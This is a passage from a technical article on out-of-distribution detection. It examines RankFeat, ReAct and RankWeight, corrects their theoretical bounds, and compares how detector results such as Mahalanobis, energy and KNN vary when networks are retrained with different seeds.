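Song and colleagues based the method on measurements from ResNetv2-101, a later and deeper version of ResNet, trained on ImageNet-1K. Their OOD images came from iNaturalist, Textures and two collections of scene photographs, SUN and Places. The largest singular value tended to be much larger for OOD images than for ID images, while the next few were about the same size for both. The first component's share of the sum of squared singular values, $s_1^2 / \sum_i s_i^2$, averaged 28.6% on ImageNet-1K and between 35.2% (Places) and 42.2% (Textures) on the OOD sets.

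This difference comes from training. In a network with random weights, ID and OOD images had similar singular values, and the gap widened during training. Song and colleagues conjecture that a trained network finds many different patterns in a familiar image and fewer in an unfamiliar one. Whether or not they are right, the measurements show that RankFeat depends on something the network acquires during training, and another training run could produce more or less of it. The next section reports how much RankFeat's results vary between seeds.

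Removing the first component also changed the predicted class for most OOD images but left it unchanged for most ID images. Song and colleagues conclude that this component largely determines the overconfident predictions on OOD images. The result also fits a simpler explanation. The network may have only weak evidence for any class in an OOD image, so many alterations of similar size would change its prediction.

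They also compared the feature maps with random matrices. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes how the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are distributed when the underlying data are pure noise. For 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD feature maps, Song and colleagues measured how far the actual eigenvalues were from the best-fitting distribution of this kind, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions:

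| Feature map | ID, original | ID, first component removed | OOD, original | OOD, first component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 4 | 18.36 | 17.07 | 18.24 | 15.79 |
| Block 3 | 11.27 | 9.84 | 11.18 | 8.71 |

Removal brings the OOD maps closer to noise than the ID maps, which suggests that less structure remains in them, but even the altered OOD maps are far from random. The comparison also isn't independent of the first observation. The noise distribution has no single very large eigenvalue, so removing a larger one should improve the fit more.

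In a control experiment, Song and colleagues kept only the first component of the Block 4 map and got an average FPR95 of 58.5%, clearly better than the 71.0% of plain energy. This complicates the explanation that the first component makes OOD images look familiar, because a score based on that component alone should then be a poor detector. Removing the first component worked better still, at 39.7%, while removing the first two gave 57.9% and the first three 61.9%. These results support removing exactly one component on this network, but the first component evidently also carries information that helps to tell ID from OOD images.

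### The upper-bound argument

Song and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They derive an upper bound on the RankFeat score and argue that subtracting a larger $s_1$ lowers it more. For a network in which pooling and the linear layer follow directly after the feature map, the argument runs as follows. The negative energy is at most the largest logit plus $\log K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. The largest logit can't exceed the sum of what the remaining components contribute, plus the largest constant. This gives

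$$\text{score} < \frac{w}{P}\sum_{i\ge 2} s_i + \beta + \log K$$

Here $w$ is the largest sum of absolute weights for any one class, and $\beta$ is the largest absolute value in $b$. In the first example the bound is 1/2 + 0 + 0.69 = 1.19, and the actual score, 0.97, is below it.

The bound doesn't hold in general, though. One counterexample has two channels and three positions, with activations (9, 0, 0) in the first channel and (0, 6, 6) in the second, and identity weights again. The singular values are 9 and 8.49. Removing the first component leaves only the second channel, so the logits are (0, 4) and the score is 4.02, which exceeds the formula's upper bound of 8.49/3 + 0.69 = 3.52.

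The error is a step that multiplies the class weights by the pooling vector. The weights have one entry per channel and the pooling vector has one per position, so this product isn't defined. A correct derivation pools the position pattern $v_i$ first. Its average can be as large as $1/\sqrt{P}$ in absolute value, so the factor $1/P$ in the bound has to become $1/\sqrt{P}$. This raises the bound in the last example to 5.59. With the 49 positions of ResNet-50, the term containing the singular values becomes seven times as large.

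Even a correct upper bound says little about the score itself. Consider

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are 4 and 2, so the remaining component is twice as strong as in the first example and the upper bound is higher. But both rows of $X'$ average to zero, so the score is only 0.69, compared with 0.97 in the first example. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they do not mean the analysis as "a strict guarantee of the score".

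The upper bound also doesn't explain why OOD images should score lower than ID images after RankFeat subtracts the strongest component. Before the subtraction, OOD images have a higher bound because their $s_1$ is larger. The subtraction removes $s_1$ from the bound and leaves the other singular values, which the authors found to be about the same for ID and OOD images. This can explain why OOD images lose their higher bound, but it leaves the two groups with similar bounds. The changed predictions are better evidence for why OOD images score lower, because the other components still support the original class in most ID images.

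The derivation also leaves out part of the network used in the main experiment. In the InnerEye code library's version of this type of network, the last block's output passes through group normalisation and a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, before pooling. Group normalisation rescales each image's features to a standard size, so shrinking the whole feature map by a constant factor barely changes the logits. When RankFeat alters Block 3, the altered features also pass through all of Block 4 before pooling.

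### The results of 2022

The main experiment used one network, a ResNetv2-101 that Google had trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives averages over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. GradNorm measures the size of a gradient in the last layer. The Mahalanobis detector here uses input perturbation and was tuned on adversarial examples.

| Detector | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
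| MSP | 76.96% | 79.29% |
| Energy | 71.03% | 82.74% |
| Mahalanobis | 81.69% | 62.02% |
| ReAct | 57.66% | 86.67% |
| GradNorm | 54.70% | 86.71% |
| RankFeat, Block 4 | 39.69% | 87.84% |
| RankFeat, Block 3 | 45.80% | 90.80% |
| RankFeat, Blocks 3 and 4 | 36.80% | 92.15% |

Fused RankFeat had an FPR95 17.9 percentage points below that of GradNorm, the best earlier method in the comparison. This large gap comes from a single checkpoint (one saved set of trained weights), so it does not show how much the result would vary between training runs. A later section compares RankFeat with logit-based detectors on newer ImageNet benchmarks.

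On iNaturalist, altering Block 4 improved FPR95 from 64.9% with plain energy to 46.5%, but AUROC fell from 88.5% to 81.5%. Fewer OOD images passed the threshold, but those that did must have scored higher than many ID images. The same happened on four groups of organisms from the Species dataset, where average FPR95 improved from 70.9% to 58.1% while AUROC fell from 84.0% to 74.2%. In both cases, fusion with Block 3 raised AUROC above that of plain energy.

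Song and colleagues also tested two other ImageNet-1K networks. On SqueezeNet, a very small network, RankFeat on Block 4 alone had an FPR95 of 51.9%, compared with 66.2% for the best earlier method. Fusion made it slightly worse (54.1%). On a vision transformer, RankFeat's lead over the best earlier method was smaller, at 51.6% compared with 57.6%.

### ReAct limits large activations

*ReAct* (2021) also alters features before computing a logit-based score. It works on the penultimate features, after pooling, and caps each of them at a constant $c$:

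$$\bar h_j = \min(h_j, c)$$

The cap is a constant set at a percentile of the activations on ID data. At the 90th percentile, for example, 90% of ID activations lie below it. The activations are capped because OOD images tend to trigger a few very high ones.

With a cap of 1, ReAct changes the features of the first example image from (1.5, 0.5) to (1, 0.5), and the negative energy falls from 1.81 to 1.47. The features of the more even image change from (1.1, 0.9) to (1, 0.9), and its negative energy falls from 1.70 to 1.64. ReAct therefore reverses the order of the two images, as RankFeat does, but it doesn't change either predicted class.

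Song and colleagues trace the similarity between RankFeat and ReAct to $s_1$. The largest absolute entry of a matrix is at least $s_1/\sqrt{DP}$, so a large $s_1$ makes it more likely that ReAct's cap takes effect. This bound is weak. For ResNet-50, it only guarantees that the largest entry is at least 1/317 of $s_1$. They also derive an upper bound for ReAct with the same form as RankFeat's, but the derivation subtracts one norm from another where the triangle inequality only permits adding them. The two methods are related in their effect on dominant activations, but the paper doesn't prove that they work by the same mechanism.

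ReAct needs in-distribution data to set its cap and treats each channel separately. RankFeat needs no data beyond the image itself, but its first component depends on all channels together, so rescaling some of them can change what it removes (see the section on why retraining changes feature scores).

### RankWeight removes a component from the weights

In *RankFeat&RankWeight*, Song, Wang and Sebe (2023) apply the same operation to the network's weights. RankWeight subtracts the largest rank-1 component from the weight matrix of the last convolutional layer, then computes the energy score with the altered network. The decomposition is needed only once, so scoring an image takes no longer than an ordinary pass through the network.

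On the same ResNetv2-101, RankWeight alone had an average FPR95 of 52.95%, worse than RankFeat. The two together reached 16.13%, with an AUROC of 96.20%. RankWeight also improved other detectors, lowering FPR95 from 57.7% to 36.1% for ReAct and from 31.4% to 15.5% for ASH. When Song and colleagues altered weights in Blocks 1, 2 or 3 instead, the FPR95 of the combination with RankFeat rose to between 41.6% and 45.8%.

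The theory again doesn't fully explain the results. Song and colleagues show that removing the first component multiplies part of their upper bound by $\tilde s_2/\tilde s_1 \le 1$, where $\tilde s_1$ and $\tilde s_2$ are the largest and second-largest singular values of the weight matrix. But this factor depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every image and can't separate ID from OOD images.

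RankWeight also does not help every network. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, its FPR95 of 72.7% was slightly worse than the 71.3% of plain energy. Shinohara and Aizawa (2026), in *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a clearer failure with a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100:

| OOD set | Energy, FPR95 | RankWeight, FPR95 | Energy, AUROC | RankWeight, AUROC |
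|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 79.7% | 84.3% | 84.8% | 77.8% |
| Textures | 84.6% | 92.9% | 76.9% | 65.3% |
| Places | 84.5% | 87.6% | 75.0% | 71.6% |

Shinohara and Aizawa point out that removing the whole component may also discard information the network needs for ID images. Their alternative combines saved checkpoints from one training run and learns from ID training data how much of each checkpoint's first component to keep. With the network trained this way, RankWeight's AUROC on SVHN rose to 88.3%, but plain energy reached 88.4%.

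## How much the results change when a network is retrained

Retraining a network with a new seed barely changes its accuracy, but it can change the AUROC of a feature-based detector by tens of points. Szyc and colleagues measured both across ten seeds, using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and MobileNet-v2, a compact image classifier, trained on CIFAR-100. Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation over the ten seeds) was 92.73 ± 0.27% for the ResNet and 74.75 ± 0.31% for MobileNet-v2.

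They then ran seven detectors on every network: MSP, MaxLogit, energy, the Mahalanobis score, KNN and two versions of the local outlier factor (LOF), another feature-based detector. LOF compares how densely the training examples surround an input with how densely they surround its neighbours. One version measures distance in the ordinary Euclidean way and the other by the angle between feature vectors (cosine). The table gives the AUROC in percent, with the ID dataset named first:

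| Detector | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, SVHN | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.77 ± 1.09 | 85.87 ± 0.42 | 78.11 ± 4.21 | 76.53 ± 0.35 |
| MaxLogit | 84.35 ± 1.51 | 87.74 ± 0.42 | 82.47 ± 4.60 | 77.73 ± 0.54 |
| Energy | 84.27 ± 1.52 | 87.77 ± 0.42 | 82.92 ± 4.75 | 77.63 ± 0.58 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.30 ± 6.29 | 63.94 ± 6.84 | 70.52 ± 7.08 | 58.19 ± 2.25 |
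| KNN | 76.84 ± 14.89 | 64.27 ± 7.68 | 65.20 ± 7.63 | 62.04 ± 1.53 |
| LOF, Euclidean | 82.96 ± 7.03 | 60.15 ± 3.82 | 76.23 ± 3.88 | 63.46 ± 1.39 |
| LOF, cosine | 70.80 ± 6.30 | 57.76 ± 3.38 | 82.72 ± 3.47 | 65.89 ± 2.01 |

With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set for the ResNet, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC differed by 21.5 points between the best and worst seeds, compared with 1.3 points for MaxLogit. The widest gap was 50.0 points, for KNN on SVHN. Since AUROC cannot exceed 100%, the worst of those ten networks must have scored below 50%, which is worse than guessing. KNN ranked first among the seven detectors on at least one seed and last on at least one other.

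Szyc and colleagues conclude that a suitable seed could put the detectors in almost any order, which is roughly true for SVHN but not for the near-OOD pairs. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, energy came first, MaxLogit second and MSP third on all ten ResNets. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, these three logit-based scores also took the top three places on every MobileNet. The feature-based detectors' results varied a lot across the ResNets, but none came first even with its best seed.

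The logit-based scores weren't always steady, either. On the MobileNets with SVHN as the OOD set, their AUROC varied by 15 to 18 points between the best and worst seeds, while the cosine version of LOF varied by 10.

### Stopping epoch, data split and choice of OOD images

To test whether the choice of OOD images could explain a gap of 20 points, Szyc and colleagues kept one network fixed for each ID dataset and drew 10,000 OOD images at random, 100 times. The standard deviation of the AUROC was at most 0.27 points for any detector, and the highest and lowest values differed by 0.5 to 1.5 points. The choice of images therefore explains very little of the variation between seeds.

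They also saved each network after every epoch (one pass through the training data) and tested it late in training, when accuracy had levelled off. With SVHN as the OOD set, the AUROC of all the detectors still fluctuated from epoch to epoch, enough to change their ranking. AUROC was much steadier with the other CIFAR dataset as the OOD set. Since neighbouring epochs of one run gave similar results there, the 6.84-point spread between seeds in the Mahalanobis score on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 had probably arisen well before the end of training.

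Another experiment merged the original training and test sets and split them again at random ten times, in the same proportions. For the ResNet with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the pattern resembled that of the seed experiment on a smaller scale: the Mahalanobis AUROC was 82.97 ± 2.93% and MaxLogit's was 88.53 ± 0.50%. But the average Mahalanobis AUROC was 19 points higher than in the seed experiment. Accuracy was also 1.7 points higher, at 94.41%, and this gap is several times the spread within either experiment, so some other detail of the training probably differed as well.

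MobileNet gave the opposite result. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, AUROC across the new splits was 81.43 ± 7.79% for MSP, 82.14 ± 6.81% for MaxLogit and 55.78 ± 2.49% for Mahalanobis. MSP had varied by only 0.35 points across seeds on the same pair of datasets, so a detector that is stable across seeds can still be unstable across splits.

In one test, small differences in architecture also affected the logit-based scores more than the Mahalanobis score. Szyc and colleagues trained three public versions of a ResNet with about 100 layers, which many papers all call "ResNet". Their accuracy ranged from 92.9% to 94.5%. With SVHN as the OOD set, MaxLogit's AUROC ranged from 70.1% to 89.0%, and the Mahalanobis AUROC only from 89.7% to 91.3%. Each version was trained once, so some of MaxLogit's 19-point gap may be due to the seed, but its standard deviation over seeds was only 1.5 points on this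 pair of datasets.

Changing the augmentation had even larger effects. With MixUp, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, the ResNet's AUROC on SVHN was 29.1% for the energy score and 89.3% for the Mahalanobis score. With CoarseDropout, which blanks out parts of the training images, it was 87.7% for energy and 60.3% for Mahalanobis. These comparisons changed the training recipe rather than the seed, but they show that logit-based scores such as energy are not stable under every change to training.

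### RankFeat and Mahalanobis on retrained ImageNet networks

The networks of Szyc and colleagues were trained on small images, and the seven detectors did not include RankFeat. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, filled both gaps. They trained DenseNet121, a convolutional network about a third the size of ResNet-50, on ImageNet-1K with five different seeds. Accuracy ranged only from 74.25% to 74.46%. The table gives the lowest and highest FPR95 among the five networks:

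| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.7–61.0% | 68.8–71.1% | 70.9–74.1% | 64.4–67.9% |
| Energy | 52.9–60.9% | 53.3–57.9% | 59.8–64.4% | 49.9–53.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 88.4–93.3% | 82.1–86.8% | 81.0–85.5% | 43.6–65.2% |
| RankFeat | 46.6–84.7% | 34.7–75.5% | 50.7–80.0% | 22.5–49.9% |

RankFeat's results differed by at least 27 points across the five networks on every OOD set. Averaged over the four sets, its FPR95 was 43.1% on the best network and 70.2% on the worst, while energy's stayed between 54.2% and 57.6%. RankFeat beat energy on three networks and lost on the other two, so someone who trained only one network could have concluded that either method was better.

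The 27-point difference between the best and worst seeds is larger than RankFeat's 17.9-point lead over the best earlier method in the single-network test by Song and colleagues.

For the Mahalanobis row, Fang and colleagues used the original multi-layer detector, tuned on adversarial examples made from 500 randomly chosen images. The results therefore include some variation from the detector's own random choices and don't directly measure the stability of the plain penultimate-layer score. On Textures, the detector's AUROC ranged from 58.3% to 75.5%, while the energy score's stayed between 86.5% and 87.1%.

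Across five ResNet-50 networks trained with different seeds, RankFeat's FPR95 on iNaturalist still ranged from 78.3% to 95.5%, and its AUROC from 46.8% to 72.2%. With these networks, though, energy had a lower average FPR95 than RankFeat regardless of the seed. Averaged over the four OOD sets, RankFeat's best network had an FPR95 of 72.5%, while energy's worst had 58.9%. The Mahalanobis AUROC on Textures ranged from 67.5% to 88.2%.

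Fang and colleagues trained three T2T-ViT-14 vision transformers, with accuracies between 81.3% and 81.5%. On iNaturalist, the Mahalanobis AUROC ranged from 37.8% to 54.6%, and MSP's from 89.0% to 89.8%. RankFeat's FPR95 ranged from 52.4% to 68.1% on Textures, but its average over the four OOD sets varied only from 68.0% to 71.0%, because the network that did best on Textures did worst on the other three sets.

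The most extreme Mahalanobis results came from smaller networks trained on CIFAR-10, ten per architecture. With iSUN, a collection of scene photographs, as the OOD set, the FPR95 on ResNet-18 ranged from 4.5% to 85.5%. On a wider and deeper ResNet with SVHN as the OOD set, nine networks had an FPR95 between 2.9% and 10.9%, and the tenth had 64.4%. Three networks picked at random from these ten would have a 70% chance of not including the tenth.

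### Three training runs in OpenOOD

Zhang and colleagues trained three ResNet-18 networks for OpenOOD v1.5 on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K). The table gives the standard deviation of the AUROC in percentage points. "Mahalanobis" here means the plain penultimate-layer score.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 near / far | CIFAR-100 near / far | ImageNet-200 near / far |
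|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.25 / 0.43 | 0.11 / 0.44 | 0.06 / 0.09 |
| Energy | 0.46 / 0.92 | 0.08 / 0.61 | 0.05 / 0.21 |
| Mahalanobis | 2.40 / 1.36 | 0.09 / 1.39 | 0.51 / 0.26 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.28 / 0.21 | 0.11 / 0.42 | 0.25 / 0.34 |
| RankFeat | 2.52 / 5.06 | 1.28 / 1.42 | 1.59 / 3.85 |

On CIFAR-10 near-OOD, the Mahalanobis score and RankFeat varied about ten times as much across training runs as MSP. The relative Mahalanobis score, which is computed from the same features as the Mahalanobis score, was about as stable as MSP. KNN was stable too, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points on CIFAR-10 near-OOD and 0.14 on far-OOD. The relative Mahalanobis score and KNN also had a higher average AUROC than MSP on both groups, so their stability doesn't come from consistently poor detection.

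The KNN figures are hard to reconcile with the 14.89 points that Szyc and colleagues found on SVHN. Their ResNets were less accurate (92.7% against 95.1%), and their figure is for a single OOD set, while OpenOOD averages over two near-OOD or four far-OOD sets. Averaging can hide changes in opposite directions, as with RankFeat on the vision transformer. The results of Fang and colleagues also suggest that KNN isn't unstable in general. On their ten ResNet-18 networks, its AUROC on SVHN had a standard deviation of 1.84 points, less than MSP's 2.53 and energy's 3.53.

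On CIFAR-100 near-OOD, even the plain Mahalanobis score varied by only 0.09 points, but it was consistently poor on these three networks, with an average AUROC of 58.7% compared with 80.3% for MSP. ODIN, a logit-based method, was also unstable, varying by 1.85 points on CIFAR-10 near-OOD.

Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If results are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval extends from about half the estimate to about six times it, compared with 0.7 to 1.8 times for ten runs. The true standard deviation behind the Mahalanobis figure of 0.09 could therefore be about 0.5, which would still be small. If training occasionally produces a very bad network, like the one in ten that Fang and colleagues found, even the three-run interval is too narrow.

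### Text classifiers

Szyc and colleagues found that the logit-based scores were the unstable ones in their text experiment. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, with eight seeds to sort news articles into world, sports and business, and used articles on science and technology as the OOD set. Accuracy was 97.49 ± 0.11%.

| Detector | AUROC | Gap between best and worst seed |
|---|---|---|
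| MSP | 71.06 ± 11.79% | 35.68 points |
| MaxLogit | 72.56 ± 7.54% | 23.16 points |
| Energy | 72.54 ± 7.54% | 23.18 points |
| Mahalanobis | 78.09 ± 2.57% | 8.27 points |
| KNN | 79.21 ± 5.21% | 14.76 points |
| LOF, Euclidean | 77.79 ± 3.22% | 11.04 points |
| LOF, cosine | 78.14 ± 3.27% | 11.16 points |

All four feature-based detectors had a higher average and a smaller spread than all three logit-based ones. This result comes from one model on one small task, with a single topic as the OOD set, so it doesn't establish that the pattern seen on images generally reverses for text. It does show that the pattern doesn't necessarily carry over.

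Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, fine-tuned BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa with three seeds each and saved checkpoints between 1,000 and 20,000 steps. The classifiers had converged after 3,000 steps, and the validation loss did not rise later. Even so, detection got worse with longer training for every detector they compared, except the Mahalanobis score on RoBERTa. FPR95 worsened more than AUROC.

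Their overall average AUROC is 93.8 ± 9.8% for Mahalanobis and 89.7 ± 9.1% for MSP. These standard deviations pool different datasets, language models and checkpoints as well as seeds, so they don't isolate the effect of the seed. Most of the spread could come from some datasets being harder than others.

### Seed experiments from 2025 and 2026

A more recent test of full retraining, *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), reports results from five seeds for a detector that combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers with a small trained network. Accuracy was 93.44 ± 0.13%, and the AUROC averaged over the OOD sets was 93.37 ± 0.85%, ranging from 92.1% to 94.5%. The AUROC again varied more than accuracy, by a factor of about six, but far less than in the worst cases from 2023. The test used a training loss that pulls the features of each class together, and the paper's best results came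 from a variant without this loss.

The detector itself can also be randomly initialised. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) repeated the CIFAR-10 benchmark with five initialisations of its detector on the same three trained classifiers, and reports that the detector's initialisation added much less variation than the classifier's seed.

*Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026), by contrast, uses each new seed to redraw the reference data and the test inputs, without retraining the network. The overall level of its instability measure changed by only 1.2% to 3.8% between ten seeds, depending on the dataset. Spreads "over ten seeds" are therefore not always comparable, and a small spread from resampling is no evidence that a detector would give similar results after retraining.

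Outside OOD detection, *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found a similar contrast between robustness and accuracy. It measured the share of inputs for which a mathematical proof can guarantee that small changes won't alter the prediction. Over ten seeds, this share had a standard deviation of 28.8 percentage points. For comparison, the paper cites a standard deviation of 0.1 points for the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50 over 50 seeds.

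### Comparing spreads when the averages differ

The standard deviation of AUROC was 6.84 points for Mahalanobis and 0.42 for MaxLogit, a ratio of about 16. This ratio is not an exact measure of their relative instability, because their average AUROCs were 64% and 88%, and a one-point difference doesn't mean the same thing at both levels.

Suppose the scores of ID and OOD images follow two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and their means lie $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

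$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Raising $d$ from 0 to 0.2 lifts the AUROC from 50% to 55.6%. Raising it from 2 to 2.2 lifts the AUROC only from 92.1% to 94.0%. The same change in separation therefore looks three times as large for the weaker detector.

Converting the two standard deviations into units of $d$ reduces the ratio between Mahalanobis and MaxLogit from 16 to about 9. Real scores aren't normally distributed, so the exact figure means little, but the difference is clearly too large to be a side effect of the lower average.

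FPR95 can make a poor detector look stable, because random guessing gives an FPR95 of 95% and poor detectors tend to score near that value whatever the seed. On the ResNet-50 networks of Fang and colleagues, with iNaturalist as the OOD set, FPR95 was 96.7 ± 1.0% for Mahalanobis and 56.9 ± 1.8% for MSP, which makes Mahalanobis look steadier. But its AUROC varied much more, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points compared with 0.5 for MSP.

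The same effect shrinks the gap on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Szyc and colleagues' supplementary results correspond to an FPR95 of 86.5 ± 3.5% for Mahalanobis and 59.8 ± 1.5% for MaxLogit, so the ratio of the spreads is only 2.4. A claim that one detector is "ten times as unstable" as another depends heavily on the metric.

### Which detectors vary more

The studies by Szyc, Fang and Zhang and their colleagues allow 32 comparisons of the standard deviation in detectors' AUROC when image classifiers are retrained with new seeds. The Mahalanobis score varied more than both MSP and energy in 29 of them. The three exceptions are CIFAR-100 near-OOD in OpenOOD and two comparisons on the CIFAR-10 networks of Fang and colleagues. RankFeat varied more than both MSP and energy in all 18 comparisons that include it. The comparisons are not all independent, because many share the same networks, but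 they cover seven architectures and three research groups.

On image classifiers, the results of the Mahalanobis score and RankFeat usually depend more on the seed than those of MSP and energy do. Outside images, BERT is a clear counterexample to this pattern. Nor are feature-based detectors in general less stable than logit-based ones. KNN was as steady as MSP in OpenOOD and often steadier in the CIFAR-10 results of Fang and colleagues. The relative Mahalanobis score was also steady, although the evidence for it comes from only three runs per dataset.

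## Why retraining changes feature scores while accuracy stays the same

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p$ over the training images, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Apart from regularisation, the loss depends only on these probabilities, so it does not directly constrain the positions of the feature vectors, and it does not cover kinds of image missing from the training set. Two training runs can therefore end with the same loss and accuracy but different features.

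### What the loss leaves open

The loss doesn't fully determine the logits either. Adding the same vector $u$ to every column of $W$ changes all the logits of an image by $u^\top h$. The loss stays the same, but MaxLogit and the negative energy also change by $u^\top h$, which differs between images and can change how these scores rank them.

Ordinary training removes much of this freedom. For one image, the gradient of the loss with respect to the column $w_k$ is $(p_k - y_k)h$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These gradients sum to zero over the classes, so stochastic gradient descent never changes the sum of the columns, while weight decay (a penalty on large weights) shrinks it towards zero. If the columns of $W$ and the constants in $b$ both sum to zero, the logits of every image average zero, and the negative energy becomes

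$$-E = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \log p_k$$

Energy then depends only on the class probabilities, which may be one reason it was often almost as steady as MSP in the seed experiments. The argument doesn't cover optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's gradient separately.

Training constrains a network's features much less than its predictions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) start from a known theorem in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that if two networks give the same class probabilities for every possible input, their features differ only by an invertible linear map. The theorem requires more classes than features. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, so identical probabilities on every image would not guarantee that two such networks have linearly related features.

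With enough classes, the guarantee still fails when the two networks' probabilities are only nearly equal. Nielsen and colleagues prove this by constructing pairs of networks. In one network, the classes form clusters around a circle, and each class's weight vector points at its own cluster. The other network has the same clusters in a different order, so that cats, for example, lie next to trucks instead of dogs. As the weight vectors get longer, both networks assign the same classes probabilities approaching one, and both losses approach zero. The features do not move, and no linear map turns one arrangement into the other.

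This proves that such pairs exist, but not that changing the seed produces them. Nielsen and colleagues report that some networks trained on CIFAR-10 have clearly dissimilar features despite performing similarly well. In their experiments on synthetic data, however, wider networks learned more similar features.

### A linear change of the features leaves the Mahalanobis score unchanged

Suppose retraining did nothing but replace every feature vector $h$ by $h' = Ah + c$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix and $c$ a constant vector. The last layer can compensate exactly by using the weights $A^{-\top}W$ and adjusting $b$, so every logit stays the same. The class means and the tied covariance become

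$$\mu_k' = A\mu_k + c, \qquad \Sigma' = A\,\Sigma A^\top$$

The constant $c$ drops out of $h' - \mu_k' = A(h-\mu_k)$, and the new squared distance is

$$d_k'(h') = (h-\mu_k)^\top A^\top\left(A^{-\top}\Sigma^{-1}A^{-1}\right)A\,(h-\mu_k) = d_k(h)$$

The Mahalanobis distance from each image to each class stays the same. The proof doesn't require Gaussian features, and it also holds for the relative Mahalanobis score or with a separate covariance matrix for each class.

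A mere change of basis therefore cannot explain why the score's AUROC varies between seeds. If it varies, some test images must lie elsewhere relative to the training classes. These could in principle be ID images, but the results of Fang and colleagues point to the OOD images. Between the first two of their DenseNet121 networks, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 75.5% to 58.3% on Textures but only from 71.7% to 71.1% on Places. Both comparisons use the same ID images, so a change in the ID scores alone would be unlikely to affect one so much more than the other. (Their detector reads several layers, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly.)

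Regularisation breaks the exact invariance. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mahalanobis* adds 0.000001 to each diagonal entry of $\Sigma$ before inverting it, which leaves the distance in the two-feature example at 25.25. Dividing the features by 100 and multiplying the weights by 100 would not change the classifier's outputs, but it would reduce the variances to 0.0001 and 0.000001. The added constant would then double the smaller variance, and the distance would drop to 12.75.

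### The same classifier with a different Mahalanobis score

The two-feature example also shows what kind of change does matter. Suppose a second training run leaves the class means at (0, 0) and (4, 0) and the first variance at 1, but the within-class variance of the second feature is now 0.25 instead of 0.01. The new image still has features (0.5, 0.5), so its squared distance to class A is

$$d_A = \frac{0.5^2}{1} + \frac{0.5^2}{0.25} = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25$$

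| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the second feature | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Squared distance to class A | 25.25 | 1.25 |
| Squared distance to class B | 37.25 | 13.25 |
| Probability of class A | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Decision with the 95% cutoff of 5.99 | reject | accept |

The classifier gives the second feature a weight of zero in both runs, so the probabilities match between runs for every image.

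Rescaling the second feature would not have changed the decision. If the second run had multiplied that feature by 5 for all images, its variance would also have risen from 0.01 to 0.25, but the OOD image would have moved to (0.5, 2.5) and its distance would still be 25.25. The decision flips because the training images spread out while the OOD image stays where it was, so the OOD image's second feature falls from 5 standard deviations of the training images to 1.

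The example proves that two networks with identical probabilities can give opposite Mahalanobis decisions. Experiments are needed to determine how often a new seed changes the spread along a direction this much.

### RankFeat depends on the scale of each channel

RankFeat isn't invariant even to a simple rescaling. In its first example, the feature map had 3 and 1 on the diagonal, the weights were the identity matrix, and the score was 0.97. Now multiply the second channel by 4 and divide the weights that read it by 4:

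$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac14 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The unaltered logits are still (1.5, 0.5), so the classifier is the same. But the strongest component now lies in the second channel instead of the first. Removing it leaves logits of (1.5, 0) and a score of 1.70.

The same rescaling raises the score of the more even image, with 2.2 and 1.8 on the diagonal, from 1.24 to 1.39. RankFeat ranked the first image as less familiar than this one before the rescaling, and ranks it as more familiar afterward. The energy score's ranking of the two images does not change.

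Rotating the channels leaves the singular values and the RankFeat score unchanged, provided the weights rotate with them. Multiplying all channels by the same number also leaves the score unchanged if the weights are divided by that number. Only a change in the relative scale of the channels, or a more general stretching of the channel space, can change which component is strongest.

Real networks allow this rescaling, but training restricts it. ReLU commutes with multiplication by a positive number, so a ResNet can enlarge a channel throughout its last stage and shrink the weights that read it without changing any logit. Let $p$ collect the parameters that set the channel's size, and $q$ the weights that read it. The loss $L$ is then the same for $(ap, q/a)$ as for $(p, q)$, whatever the positive factor $a$. Differentiating with respect to $a$ at $a = 1$ gives $p\cdot\nabla_p L = q\cdot\nabla_q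 L$. For very small gradient steps without weight decay, it follows that

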